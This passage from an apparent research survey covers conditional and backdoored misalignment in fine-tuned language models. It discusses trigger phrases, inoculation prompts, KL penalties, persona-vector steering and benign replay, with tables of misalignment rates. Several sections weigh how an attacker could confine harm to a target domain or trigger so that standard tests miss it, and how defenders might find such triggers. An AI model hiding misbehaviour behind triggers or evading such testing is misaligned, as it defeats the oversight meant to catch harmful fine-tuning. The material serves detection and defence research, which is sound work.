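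Saxena's triggers were less specific, and reworded versions also produced misaligned answers. In the Qwen model, the original formatting instruction produced a misalignment rate of 21.8%, and two rewordings produced 11.2% and 10.0%. In another version, the trigger was a request to open the answer with a remark about something looking like a duck. The rate was 17.5% with that trigger, 23.8% when "looks" was changed to "quacks", and 17.5% when it was changed to "walks". Saxena concludes that the models respond to meaning and not to surface wording, but his tests don't establish that, because the rewordings kept the distinctive tags and the duck phrases kept the word "duck". An unrelated formatting instruction, or an opening remark about a different animal, would have been a better test.

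Inoculation prompts, which developers use for the opposite purpose, provide the strongest evidence that wording is a poor guide. An inoculation prompt is an instruction added to the training examples that makes the bad behaviour look requested. This makes the model less likely to learn to behave badly in general, and developers remove the instruction after training. Anthropic has begun to use the technique in training Claude. However, an instruction that accompanies every bad example is much like a trigger for the model.

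Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code in eight separate runs, each with a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that described the model as malicious and evil. Testing the models with the same system prompt brought misalignment back, but this alone is weak evidence because the prompt itself asks for evil answers. System prompts that asked for a truth-seeking or a direct and honest assistant also brought misalignment back, and one that encouraged political incorrectness had an especially strong effect. Misalignment reached 31% in these tests. The harmless system prompts did not have this effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a version trained on secure code.

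They then inoculated the persona backdoor by training with a system prompt about adopting an unexpected character in role-play. All the test prompts included the formatting trigger, and only the system prompt varied. Inoculation worked well when there was no system prompt. Models from four of ten runs never identified as Hitler, and models from three others did so in at most 1% of answers, compared with 31% without inoculation. With the inoculation prompt, the rate was close to 100%. The same prompt had lowered the rate from 31% to zero in models trained without inoculation, so the inoculation training had created the link between the prompt and the persona.

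The persona also returned under a system prompt with the opposite meaning, which told the model never to adopt unexpected characters, and under some prompts that shared only a few words with the original. A prompt that asked the model to be funny when role-playing produced rates from 0% in some runs to 90% in others. This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same prompt raised the rate to 69% in models that were never inoculated. The spread between runs still makes testing harder, because two models trained on identical data in the same way can have different triggers, and a prompt that reveals the persona in one may not reveal it in the other.

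The effect on general misalignment was smaller. Without a system prompt, inoculated models gave misaligned answers in 6% of cases, compared with 11% for the other models, a reduction of about 45%. The inoculation prompt raised the rate to 13%.

A differently worded inoculation prompt, about answering as a well-known 20th-century person might, produced a much stricter trigger. The persona never appeared without the prompt and appeared in 90% of answers with it. Deleting "well-known" or "20th-century" stopped the persona from appearing, yet some complete rewordings with the same meaning still triggered it. Dubiński and colleagues treat the two cases as examples of the range of possible outcomes, and two wordings are too few to support a stronger conclusion.

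### Educational framing

Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the educational version of the insecure-code data, and its misaligned answers depended on the same kind of trigger. Across seven training runs, the models showed almost no misalignment on the standard questions, but the rate was 7.1% when the questions had a classroom framing. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with and without the framing, so the framing alone did not cause the misalignment.

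GPT-4o, trained on the same data, gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time with the framing. The conditional effect depends on the model as well as the data, so a negative result on one model is not a good reason to trust a dataset.

The rate also varied by question. In a further set of GPT-4.1 runs with the framing, it was 8.0% overall but 30.4% on the question about gender roles.

### Why an opposite instruction can work

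In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) looked for what effective prompts have in common. They inoculated two sizes of Qwen2.5 against five sets of harmful advice, again with a system prompt about a malicious assistant. The smaller models averaged 1.2% misaligned answers with an empty system prompt and 48.1% with the inoculation prompt. The team then tried other system prompts and measured how similar each was to the inoculation prompt, both in its text and in the activations it produced just before the model began to answer.

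Activations predicted the misalignment rate better than text similarity did, with rank correlations of 0.89 in the smaller models and 0.77 in the larger, against 0.67 and 0.51. In a separate test on a harmless habit, writing in capital letters, the activation measure reached 0.90 and 0.92, while text similarity had a weak negative correlation (−0.24 and −0.19). An instruction never to do something can put a model in much the same internal state as an instruction to do it, which would explain the results for the opposite prompts.

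The reported correlations are probably somewhat inflated, because Kwon and colleagues reported the layer with the highest correlation and chose the system prompts by hand. They also point out that a correlation does not show that the internal state causes the behaviour. The main obstacle for a defender is access to data, because the measure compares a prompt with the inoculated training examples or the inoculation prompt. A fine-tuning service has both, but someone who has downloaded the weights usually has neither.

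### Training on the model's own answers

Inoculation left a weaker trigger when the model learned from answers it had written itself (on-policy data) than when it learned from another model's answers (off-policy data). This is probably because the instruction alone already made the model produce these answers, so training had less to change. Dubiński and colleagues tested this with confidently wrong answers to trivia questions and with two kinds of harmful material under an educational framing. The table gives the misalignment rates when the test prompt included the training instruction or a similar framing.

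| Model and data | Another model's answers | Its own answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, wrong trivia answers | 21.6% | 11.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, wrong trivia answers | about 12% | about 12% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, wrong trivia answers, longer instruction | 18.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, wrong trivia answers, longer instruction | 16.1% | 15.1% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code, educational framing | 8.0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1, bad security advice, educational framing | 11.6% | 0% |
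| Qwen3-32B, bad security advice, educational framing | 3.3% | 1.3% |

When GPT-4.1 was trained on its own wrong trivia answers, only the exact trigger instruction still produced misalignment; a harmless variant and an opposite instruction did not. On-policy data thus made the trigger weaker and more specific, which helps users but makes it harder for testers to guess. On-policy data gave Qwen3-32B almost no benefit on trivia. Similarly, adding written reasoning to the training answers lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's misalignment rate from 6.3% to 3.1% but did not help Qwen3-32B.

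The benefit depends on the framing. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to 76.8% of the standard questions after training on its own bad security advice with no educational excuse, compared with 56.3% after training on another model's advice.

### Looking for a trigger without knowing it

Once a tester has a prompt that triggers misaligned behaviour, they need far fewer answers to see it. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer, the tester needs 41 answers at the educational models' 7.1% rate and 5 at a rate of 48.1%, compared with 249 at the 1.2% rate that Kwon and colleagues measured with an empty system prompt. A tester limited to a fixed number of answers is therefore more likely to find misaligned behaviour by sampling a few answers to each of many different prompts.

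The experiments suggest testing a model with ordinary system prompts (including virtuous ones), role-play and classroom framings, unusual formatting instructions, code templates, and questions about many named people and subjects. Each answer should be compared with the base model's answer to the same prompt, because any model may answer badly when told to be evil or offensive. A fine-tuning service doesn't have to guess the trigger, because it can copy whatever recurs in the customer's training prompts into its test questions. This is in effect how Dubiński and colleagues exposed the educational models. They doubt that testers who can't see the training prompts would find the right cue, or that an exhaustive search would be practical.

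A brute-force search is possible when the trigger is a single word. Petrowitsch and colleagues appended each token in a vocabulary of about 72,600 to three clean prompts and ranked the tokens by how much they changed the start of the suspect model's answer relative to the base model. The trigger word ranked second in the fully fine-tuned compliance model but 19,424th in the matched control, so the search had found the backdoor and not just an unusual word from the training prompts. In the LoRA version, the trigger ranked 1,196th, which is too low for a tester checking candidates by hand but within reach of an automated check.

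The search missed the other four backdoors, whose triggers ranked between 3,951st and 40,660th. The whale remarks come after the first sentence of an answer, so a test of the answer's opening can't detect them, and a single token may not be an adequate substitute for a marker string. Searching longer strings is infeasible, because two arbitrary tokens from the same vocabulary make 5.3 billion combinations and three make about 380 trillion. If a backdoor responds only to the exact string, a defender limited to prompts is unlikely ever to find it, and one who has the weights of both models would do better to compare them directly.

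## Experiments that penalise drift from the base model

A KL penalty, which penalises a model for diverging from its base model during fine-tuning, can suppress off-target misbehaviour without a trigger. Researchers have tested such penalties as defences, but experiments that report both in-domain and off-target behaviour can also indicate whether an attacker could use them to confine misbehaviour to the target domain.

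### The penalised loss

Kaczér and colleagues trained their models to minimise

L(θ) = L_CE(θ) + λ D_KL(θ, θ₀).

Here θ are the weights being trained and θ₀ are the base model's weights, which stay fixed. L_CE is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, cross-entropy averaged over the tokens of the training answers. D_KL is the divergence between the two models, and λ controls how strongly it is penalised. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary fine-tuning, while a very large λ keeps the trained model almost identical to the base model.

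Kaczér and colleagues computed the divergence on the training examples themselves. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, write out a term of this kind token by token. Leaving aside a step that smooths the probabilities, it is

D_KL = Σ D(pₖ‖qₖ),

where pₖ and qₖ are the base model's and the new model's probabilities for the kth token of a training answer, given the prompt and the answer so far. With the base model in first place, the penalty grows most when the new model abandons tokens that its base thought likely. The calculation is cheap under LoRA, because switching off the added update restores the base model.

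### Two models and four harmful datasets

Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B on four datasets of subtly harmful answers: insecure code and bad legal, medical and security advice. Each run used 5,400 examples. They tested off-target behaviour with the eight standard questions, each in three formats, and in-domain behaviour with 30 held-out questions from the dataset used in that run. GPT-4o mini judged all the answers. The researchers tried five penalty strengths on the smaller model and chose a middle one, which removed about 90% of the off-target misalignment and left some of the in-domain behaviour. The table gives the rates without and with that penalty, and the suppression and retention calculated from them.

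| Model and data | Off-target rate | In-domain rate | Suppression | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, insecure code | 4.01% → 0.38% | 51.60% → 25.69% | 90.5% | 49.8% |
| 7B, legal advice | 25.29% → 2.21% | 22.73% → 8.73% | 91.3% | 38.4% |
| 7B, medical advice | 19.75% → 1.58% | 51.73% → 35.77% | 92.0% | 69.1% |
| 7B, security advice | 26.25% → 2.04% | 16.83% → 6.57% | 92.2% | 39.0% |
| 32B, insecure code | 4.18% → 0.00% | 56.67% → 23.15% | 100% | 40.9% |
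| 32B, legal advice | 40.83% → 5.83% | 31.33% → 7.67% | 85.7% | 24.5% |
| 32B, medical advice | 35.42% → 2.50% | 64.33% → 37.67% | 92.9% | 58.6% |
| 32B, security advice | 40.83% → 2.92% | 25.33% → 6.33% | 92.8% | 25.0% |

The penalty partly helped both defenders and attackers. It removed more than half of the in-domain harm on most of the datasets, but the smaller medical model still gave misaligned answers to over a third of medical questions while looking nearly normal elsewhere. The larger model retained less in-domain harm on every dataset.

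For code, the retention figure overstates how much in-domain harm remained under the penalty, because the matched control already had a rate of 14.64%. After subtracting that baseline, the penalised 7B model kept only about 30% of the harm. The advice figures need no correction because their controls stayed below 1%.

On medical advice, the penalty cut the share of off-target answers that were incoherent from 11.21% to 0.54%, so garbled answers do not explain the suppression. Incoherence is more of a problem for the in-domain rates, because the judge marked 43.73% of the 7B model's in-domain security answers as incoherent without the penalty and 2.90% with it. If some of the incoherent answers given without the penalty were also bad advice, the penalty removed more of the harm than 39.0% retention suggests.

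Every rate in the table comes from a single training run. For the legal model, the table gives rates of 2.21% and 8.73%, but Kaczér and colleagues' comparison of penalty strengths gives 2.96% and 9.20% at the same strength. Those rates would make suppression 88.3% and retention 40.5%, so differences of two or three points between datasets mean little. When the team rescored a subset with GPT-4o, the ranking of the methods held, although the absolute scores could shift.

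For the advice models, changing the penalty's strength mostly traded retention of the in-domain rate against suppression of off-target misalignment. A weaker penalty retained 86% to 102% of the in-domain rate but suppressed only 27% to 48% of the off-target misalignment. The two strongest penalties suppressed at least 99% of the off-target misalignment on all four datasets but retained at most 21% of the in-domain rate.

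The exception was insecure code, where the same weak penalty gave 86.5% suppression with 97.3% retention, much closer to what an attacker would want. Fine-tuning on code of any kind probably caused part of the off-target rate, since the matched control had one too, and a light penalty may be enough to remove that part. The suppression figure is also less reliable than those for advice because the starting rate was low.

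### Why the penalty holds back the task as well

The penalty applies to the very answers that the model is supposed to learn, so it opposes the cross-entropy term on every example. The earlier model that can answer only "No" or "Yes" shows how. Suppose that the base model gives the harmful "Yes" a probability of 0.1 and that every training answer is "Yes". Ordinary fine-tuning pushes the probability q towards 1. With λ = 1 and the new model in first place in the divergence, the loss becomes

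−ln q + q ln(q/0.1) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/0.9),

which is lowest at q ≈ 0.48. If the base model had started at 0.5, the lowest point would be at 0.78, and if it had started at 0.001, at only 0.18. The less likely the base model thinks an answer, the more the penalty holds it back, whether the answer is harmful or merely unfamiliar. (The value of λ in this example can't be compared with those in the experiments, which depend on how a program sums or averages the terms.)

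Kaczér and colleagues exposed this weakness with a harmless operator-swap task, in which the model simplifies arithmetic expressions whose symbols have exchanged meanings, so that a plus sign may mean multiplication. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the three swapped versions. With the KL penalty, accuracy was 0%, 1% and 0%, the same as the base model. The penalised model still reached 48.2% on the version with normal symbols.

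A capable model assigns nearly all its probability to the usual meaning of a plus sign, so the answers it has to learn start with tiny probabilities. Errors also compound across steps. If each step has a 0.18 probability of being correct, as in the last case above, the probability of getting three in a row correct is about 0.006.

On Faroese question answering, the penalised model reached 44.55%, slightly above the 41.60% of ordinary fine-tuning. This task had looked at least as hard, because the base model scored 0% and has probably seen little of the language. Kaczér and colleagues don't explain the difference. One likely reason is that the answers are passages copied from a given text, so the base model may already give the right words a fair probability and fail on the exact form. The task would then contradict much less of what the model has learned. The three-point gain comes from one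 run, so it is weak evidence that the penalty helps.

Reinforcement learning on school mathematics gave a result between these two. Without a penalty, training raised a 3B model's accuracy from 66.3% to 90.7%, averaged over three seeds. With three KL penalties of increasing strength, accuracy reached 87.7%, 78.3% and 61.3%, so the strongest penalty left the model less accurate than before training. A service that applied a strong penalty to every job would therefore reduce what some honest customers gain from training.

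### Penalising features instead of outputs

A penalty can also act on a model's activations. LDIFS penalises the squared distance between the model's activations and the base model's, which Kaczér and colleagues measured at every fifth layer. They also tried preventive steering with a persona vector, which has the same purpose but does not penalise drift. The vector is the average difference in activations between answers given under an "evil" system prompt and under a helpful one. Adding it to the activations during training already produces the bad trait, so there is less pressure on the weights to change in that direction. The trainer removes the vector afterwards.

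The results for the 7B model, with suppression first and retention second, were as follows.

| Data | Feature distance | Persona vector |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 9.2%, 102.7% | 98.0%, 99.4% |
| Legal advice | −5.8%, 96.9% | 96.0%, 17.3% |
| Medical advice | −2.3%, 99.1% | 99.1%, 57.4% |
| Security advice | 7.0%, 105.2% | 93.3%, 36.7% |

The feature-distance penalty barely changed either rate, even when the team varied its strength a hundredfold. Because the model still learned the harmful task, the penalty was probably too weak throughout that range to affect training much, so the result is poor evidence that activation penalties can't work.

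Persona vectors suppressed more than the KL penalty on every dataset, but retention varied widely. On code, steering removed almost all the off-target misalignment and almost none of the harm. With weaker steering, the medical model also came close to this, at 92.6% suppression and 95.7% retention. The 32B model behaved quite differently on advice, where retention was between 3% and 8%, so steering there mostly prevented the harmful learning. On code it still kept 82%. Steering was also costly in the reinforcement-learning test, where accuracy ended at 66.0% or 38.3% depending on the strength. (Benign examples mixed into the training data kept more of the in-domain harm than either method did on advice.)

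A more selective penalty gave stronger evidence that harm and side effects can be separated. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B for features that produce misalignment when strengthened and reduce it when weakened. They chose 20 and penalised the model only when fine-tuning pushed one of them past its base level in the harmful direction. Averaged over six harmful domains and two seeds, the penalty suppressed 93% of the off-target misalignment and lowered the in-domain score by about 4%. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points. The features came from a model trained on bad financial advice, but penalising them also worked in the other domains.

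For comparison, Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested a KL penalty at eight strengths on the same six domains. It typically reduced in-domain behaviour more for a similar amount of suppression. This agrees with the results on Qwen, although the base model, the 29 off-target questions and the two judge models were all different. The trade-off therefore seems to come from the KL penalty on the training data, not from any particular judge or test.

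### KL strength in subliminal learning

In subliminal learning, the training data contains no visible harm. A teacher model is instructed to have some trait and writes data that seems unrelated to that trait, such as lists of numbers. A student model built from the same base model can pick up the trait when it is fine-tuned on this data.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on number sequences from a malicious teacher, under KL penalties of different strengths. In the table below, the misaligned rate is the share of valid answers that a Qwen2.5-32B judge scored as misaligned, on eight open questions with 20 samples each. Task accuracy is measured on the number sequences. Each figure is an average over three seeds.

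| Relative KL strength | Misaligned rate | Suppression | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 29.55% | – | 99.87% |
| 1 | 26.29% | 11.0% | 99.16% |
| 2 | 20.06% | 32.1% | 96.36% |
| 3 | 13.58% | 54.0% | 93.38% |
| 4 | 9.87% | 66.6% | 91.11% |
| 10 | 3.57% | 87.9% | 87.55% |

The intended task, continuing a list of numbers, is harmless, so accuracy on it doesn't measure how much harmful behaviour a model retains. The sweep shows only that the penalty removes an unwanted trait while reducing task accuracy, by about 12 percentage points at the strongest setting. The misaligned rates are also noisy, with a standard deviation of 5.24 points at relative strength 4 and 3.19 at strength 10. Penalising movement in one direction associated with the trait lowered the misaligned rate to 6.45% with no loss of accuracy. Like the selective penalty on 20 features, this worked better than penalising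 all change, but the designer has to know which trait to look for.

Yanagisawa and colleagues found that the timing of the penalty also matters. They studied animal preferences that models picked up from a teacher's worked solutions to maths problems. A penalty early in training gave a better balance between learning the maths and avoiding the preference than one near the end. But their measure partly favours this result. It averages the preference over all of training, so an early penalty can lower the average even if the preference rises later.

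Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, report the opposite effect of holding a model close to its base. They trained small models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers selected to carry a hidden liking for owls, and a larger KL weight strengthened the liking the models acquired. Penalising the size of the weight change also strengthened hidden preferences in models trained on number sequences. They suggest that such constraints favour simple solutions, and that a general preference is a simpler change than many separate adjustments to fit the data.

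The studies tested slightly different things. Feng and colleagues report each configuration at the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer, so their results show how much of the trait a penalised model can acquire, not what happens when someone adds a penalty to a fixed training recipe. Preference training also uses the KL weight differently from the loss above. Still, the disagreement is a good reason not to treat all constraints as interchangeable. If general misalignment takes a smaller weight change than narrow misalignment, as Soligo and colleagues argued, a penalty on weight change could favour general misalignment.

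### After the penalty stops

A penalty acts only during training. Feng and colleagues report that Soligo and colleagues used a KL penalty to train a narrowly misaligned model. According to Kaczér and colleagues, the misalignment became general again after minimal further training without the penalty. This fits the argument that the narrow solution is less stable, since the penalty had kept the model at a point that ordinary training would tend to leave.

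This fragility suggests that a defender could test a suspect model by fine-tuning it briefly without a penalty and then repeating the off-target questions. Kaczér and colleagues don't specify what data the further training used, so it is unclear how practical the test would be. If it takes more of the original harmful examples, a fine-tuning service could run it, but someone who had only downloaded the weights could not. A positive result would also be hard to interpret unless the defender gave the base model the same extra training, because the new examples might themselves cause the misalignment.

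Misalignment can also return while a penalty is still applied. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer with their 20 features blocked, the off-target rate gradually rose, even under strong penalties. Freezing the later layers didn't prevent this. They searched again and found other features in the same layer that could produce misalignment, and blocking those as well kept the rate lower. This result concerns blocking selected features and doesn't show that a KL penalty would fail in the same way.

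### When the attacker sets the penalty

None of these teams was trying to hide a harmful model. Kaczér and colleagues wanted a setting that a service could apply without knowing what its customers were training, and they took surviving in-domain harm as a sign that a method does not block learning indiscriminately. An attacker knows which behaviour should survive and can reject any run that loses it, so they might be able to keep more of it than the KL penalty did in these experiments. The selective penalty in *BLOCK-EM* already kept far more.

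At the strength used in the first table, the KL penalty makes misalignment harder to detect but doesn't hide it completely. With the penalty, a tester would need 189 independent answers from the 7B medical model for a 95% chance of seeing a misaligned one, compared with 14 without it. In the usual 1,200 answers, the penalised medical model would give about 19 misaligned answers, and its base model would give one. The penalised code model would give about five, fewer than the 16 expected from an ordinary fine-tune on secure code. After steering with a persona vector, the medical model would give about two.

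These counts come from the standard questions, so they could miss misalignment that appears only on other prompts. Dubiński and colleagues found that three other interventions could leave misalignment that appeared only on prompts resembling the training data, but they did not test a KL penalty. It remains unknown whether a KL penalty can do the same.

A service that applies a penalty to every job also reduces the out-of-domain misalignment that could warn it of harmful fine-tuning, so it would need to test in-domain behaviour directly. It can do this with few questions because it has the customer's prompts. At the penalised medical model's in-domain misalignment rate of 35.77%, seven medical questions give a 95% chance of at least one misaligned answer. Someone who has only the weights would first have to guess that the subject is medicine.

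## Experiments that mix in or add benign training data

A KL penalty applies to the harmful answers, so it weakens both the side effects and what the model learns from those answers. Replay leaves the harmful answers unchanged and mixes in benign examples, usually ordinary requests with good answers.

Kaczér and colleagues use the persona account to explain the effect of mixing in benign data. On this account, a model with a generally bad character would seldom give the good answers in the benign examples. The base model already handles ordinary requests well, so these examples add little to the loss at first. When misbehaviour starts to spread, the loss on them rises and training pushes it back down.

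A few benign examples are enough to favor a model that treats harmful and benign prompts differently. Suppose there are 20 harmful examples for every benign one, and the model must give bad answers at the same rate on all prompts. The lowest average loss it can reach is 0.191, at a rate of 20/21, and the one benign example accounts for about three quarters of that loss. A model that tells the two kinds of prompt apart can bring the loss close to zero. The arithmetic is the same as in the trigger experiments, with the subject of the harmful data in place of the trigger. No example in the mixture pairs a prompt on that subject with a good answer, so nothing in the mixture trains the model against bad answers there.

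### Replay at five per cent

Kaczér and colleagues tested replay on the same models and harmful datasets they used to test their KL penalty. They drew benign examples at random from the harmless part of WildGuardMix, a mostly synthetic collection of requests and answers. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B when the amount of benign data was 5% of the amount of harmful data.

| Data | Off-target rate | In-domain rate | Suppression | Retention |
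|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.01% → 0.58% | 51.60% → 51.69% | 85.5% | 100.2% |
| Legal advice | 25.29% → 2.33% | 22.73% → 21.20% | 90.8% | 93.3% |
| Medical advice | 19.75% → 4.42% | 51.73% → 52.00% | 77.6% | 100.5% |
| Security advice | 26.25% → 1.38% | 16.83% → 17.23% | 94.7% | 102.4% |

The KL penalty had retained between 38% and 69% of the in-domain harm on these datasets, while replay retained nearly all of it. These are single runs, so the retention figures just above 100% are probably noise. Adding more benign data reduced off-target harm further. On medical advice, where 5% benign data worked least well, 50% brought the off-target rate down to 0.52% and left the in-domain rate at 50.80%.

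The 32B model needed more benign data. With 5%, its off-target rate on medical advice fell from 35.42% to 11.33%, and with 50%, it fell to 1.29%. The model also lost slightly more of the in-domain harm, retaining 84% on security advice with 5% benign data.

Replay interfered very little with honest customers' fine-tuning. On the operator-swap task, which the model could not learn under the KL penalty, accuracy with replay stayed within 1.5 points of ordinary fine-tuning.

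Replaying benign data made the 7B model's off-target answers less coherent. Averaged over the four datasets, 18.1% were incoherent without replay, 18.5% with 5% benign data and 29.6% with 20%. On security advice, the share rose from 19.38% to 26.05% with 5% benign data. This increase is too small to explain the suppression. If the published rates are shares of all answers, counting only the coherent ones would still give 94.3% suppression on that dataset. The 32B model did not lose coherence, with an average of 7.7% incoherent answers without replay and 7.1% with 50% benign data.

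### Choosing the benign examples

Kaczér and colleagues then looked for benign examples that would each help more. They trained several misaligned models on harmful datasets other than the one under test, and compared how improbable each benign answer was for those models and for the aligned one. They measured this by average loss per token, which is also the basis of perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts a text. An answer scores higher the more its loss rises under the misaligned models. For example, an answer with a loss of 1.0 under the aligned model and 1.5 under the misaligned ones scores about 0.5, and one with losses of 1.0 and 1.1 scores about 0.1.

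Many of the top examples were refusals, which misaligned models often fail to give. Training on them made answers to general questions less coherent, so the team filtered them out by keyword. With 5% of the filtered data, average suppression on the 7B model rose from 87.2% to 94.3%, and only 13.4% of off-target answers were incoherent, fewer than without any replay. Retention was at least 95.6% on every dataset.

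On the 32B model, the advantage of selection was less clear at this dose. The off-target rate on legal advice was 4.01% with selected data and 3.21% with random data. Selection without the refusal filter did much worse, at 13.77%. At the 50% dose, selected data did better than random data.

Using benign answers that the base model had written itself also avoided most of the incoherence in the 7B model (14.5% on average at the 20% dose, against 29.6% with borrowed answers), so the unfamiliar style of the borrowed answers probably caused some of it.

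Selection adds little compute for a fine-tuning service, which scores the pool of benign examples once and then does about 5% more training on each job. But the in-domain harm survives almost intact, which is a very bad result for anyone who relies on off-target answers to warn them of it.

### Poisonous fish recipes

The standard questions can't show whether replay has removed the broad misalignment or tied it to the subject of the harmful data. Dubiński and colleagues tested this with harmful and benign data that differed in only one respect. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes in which every fish or seafood dish contained something poisonous and every other dish was safe. Poisonous recipes made up 10%, 20% or 30% of the data.

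Dubiński and colleagues asked each model the eight standard questions and a sea-related version of each. GPT-4o trained on the 20% mix gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. On the sea-related versions, it gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when asked about being bored on a fishing trip, 4.3% when asked about making a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 1.4% when asked about a seafood dinner party with historical figures. They call this conditional misalignment: the model misbehaves broadly, but only when the prompt shares something with the harmful training data.

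TruthfulQA, a second standard test, also revealed no problem. It measures whether a model chooses true answers over common misconceptions, and the recipe model did as well on it as the original GPT-4o. Models with ordinary emergent misalignment had scored only 47.4%.

Misalignment was less confined to sea-related questions in GPT-4.1, which gave misaligned answers to several ordinary questions even when only 10% of the recipes were poisonous. In both models, misalignment rose with the share of poisonous recipes, and at higher shares it began to appear in answers to ordinary questions. There is also some doubt about how broad the sea-related misbehaviour was, because a dangerous suggestion about a seafood dinner is close to what the model was trained to give.

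### Insecure code among ordinary chat

That doubt matters less for the second design, in which the harmful examples were insecure code and the benign ones were helpful answers to everyday requests. Dubiński and colleagues varied the share of insecure code from 0% to 100% and trained three models for most of the mixes. They then asked the models the standard questions, either on their own or with a system prompt requesting the answer as Python code.

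| Model | Standard questions, mixes up to 90% insecure code | Coding prompt, 20% mix | Coding prompt, 90% mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

GPT-4o fine-tuned only on insecure code gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, but mixing in one benign example for every nine insecure ones made it look almost normal. At the 20% mix, a tester would need 12 answers with the coding prompt, or about 750 or more with the standard questions alone, for a 95% chance of seeing a misaligned one. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers with the coding prompt.

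The exact wording of the coding prompt wasn't essential. Web-application templates and fill-in-the-blank code also brought misalignment back, and a note that the user was a professional Python programmer had a more moderate effect. A mix with only 5% insecure code still left some misalignment under the coding prompt. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the same pattern with both insecure code and bad security advice. For the security advice, the cue was a request to explain things as if to a complete beginner, which many real users might write.

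Under the coding prompt, the average misalignment rate rose steadily with the share of insecure code, but the rates on individual questions did not. When the tester offered GPT-4o a wish, misalignment was higher at an intermediate mix than at one with more insecure code. This is unlikely to be chance, because the team trained six models at each of three mixes and the confidence intervals for the peak and the trough did not overlap. Some other questions showed no effect until the share of insecure code passed a threshold. A tester who relied on one question could rank the model trained on more harmful data as safer.

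Benign data doesn't always suppress misalignment, even on standard questions. Epifano (*Correct, Don't Delete*, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B on equal parts of bad medical advice and ordinary chat, and 28.5% of the coherent answers to 56 open questions were still misaligned. The update had rank 1 and changed a single layer, so it may have been too small to learn separate behaviour for separate subjects. This is only a guess, because the model, data and questions also differed from those in the other studies.

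### Benign training afterwards

A developer who discovers misalignment might try to remove it with more training. Dubiński and colleagues tested this in their third design by fine-tuning models on insecure code alone and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 benign chat examples. After 10,000 examples, GPT-4o looked aligned on the standard questions and on TruthfulQA. But with the coding prompt, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without that prompt.

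That ratio rests on very few answers. With eight questions, 100 answers to each and three training runs, 0.41% is about ten misaligned answers, compared with one. In the model examined most closely, the misaligned answers came from only two of the eight questions. The same pattern appeared in GPT-4.1, in DeepSeek-V3.1 with up to about 43,000 benign examples, and with benign data from another source, so the remaining misalignment is probably real, though small. Even a tester who knew the right prompt would need about 730 answers to be fairly sure of seeing a misaligned one. Later training seems to have come much closer to removing the broad misalignment than mixing did.

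Epifano's experiments suggest that this happens because the harmful examples in a mixture keep teaching the harmful task until training ends, whereas later training does nothing to maintain it. Epifano briefly trained the model with the 28.5% misalignment rate on one of three further sets of examples. The quality scores below rate answers to held-out medical questions from 0 to 100 and are derived from the reported differences.

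| Further training | Off-target misalignment | Quality of medical answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | about 22 |
| Ordinary chat | 14.9% | about 60 |
| Correct answers to other medical questions | 2.5% | about 73 |
| Correct answers to the original questions | 2.4% | about 75 |

The original Qwen model scored 85.5 for quality. Training on ordinary chat therefore undid more than half of the in-domain damage without any deliberate medical corrections, and training on the corrections undid most of it. Replay did nearly the opposite in Kaczér and colleagues' tests, removing the side effects but leaving the in-domain harm. Epifano did not test prompts that resembled the training data and leaves open whether the repair removed the tendency or only suppressed it.

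Removing bad examples before training reduced misalignment much less than correcting them. Deleting half of the bad medical answers from the mixture lowered the misalignment rate only from 28.5% to 26.3%, while replacing them with correct answers lowered it to 14.1%. A service that deletes some of a customer's harmful rows may therefore still produce a misaligned model.

Reports of very quick repair need some caution. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found that as few as 40 safe examples seemed to realign a model trained on risky financial advice, and that a second round of training on risky advice then failed to misalign it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the team matched the lengths, the rapid repair largely disappeared, and the realigned model could become misaligned again. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026)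 reports low misalignment in three open models after later training on most kinds of aligned data. Its figures come from broad questions, which conditionally misaligned models answer without showing misalignment.

### Why the subject becomes a cue

*ContextLift* (Mai and Kaczér, 2026) describes conditional misalignment as a spurious correlation. A prompt contains a situation and a request. In a dataset of bad security advice, every prompt describes a security situation and every answer is bad, while the benign examples have neither the situation nor the bad answer. The model can therefore predict a bad answer from the situation alone, whether or not the user asks for security advice. More benign data of the same kind can't correct this, because it never pairs a security situation with a good answer.

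They tested the idea on Qwen2.5-7B with three of Kaczér and colleagues' datasets. The cue was one sentence about the user's situation, placed before a standard question. For example, a user might mention being busy changing passwords at work and then ask how to make a quick buck. They compared generic benign data with an equal amount of benign data in which half the prompts also mentioned a situation taken from the customer's data. All rates below are shares of coherent answers over three training runs.

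| Harmful data | Benign data added | Standard questions | With a cue | In-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | None | 36.0% | 63.4% | 91.3% |
| Security | Generic | 1.9% | 18.9% | 93.8% |
| Security | With situations | 1.2% | 2.6% | 92.9% |
| Legal | None | 37.7% | 69.5% | 94.1% |
| Legal | Generic | 2.9% | 41.9% | 94.1% |
| Legal | With situations | 1.7% | 6.1% | 93.9% |
| Medical | None | 34.4% | 75.3% | 98.3% |
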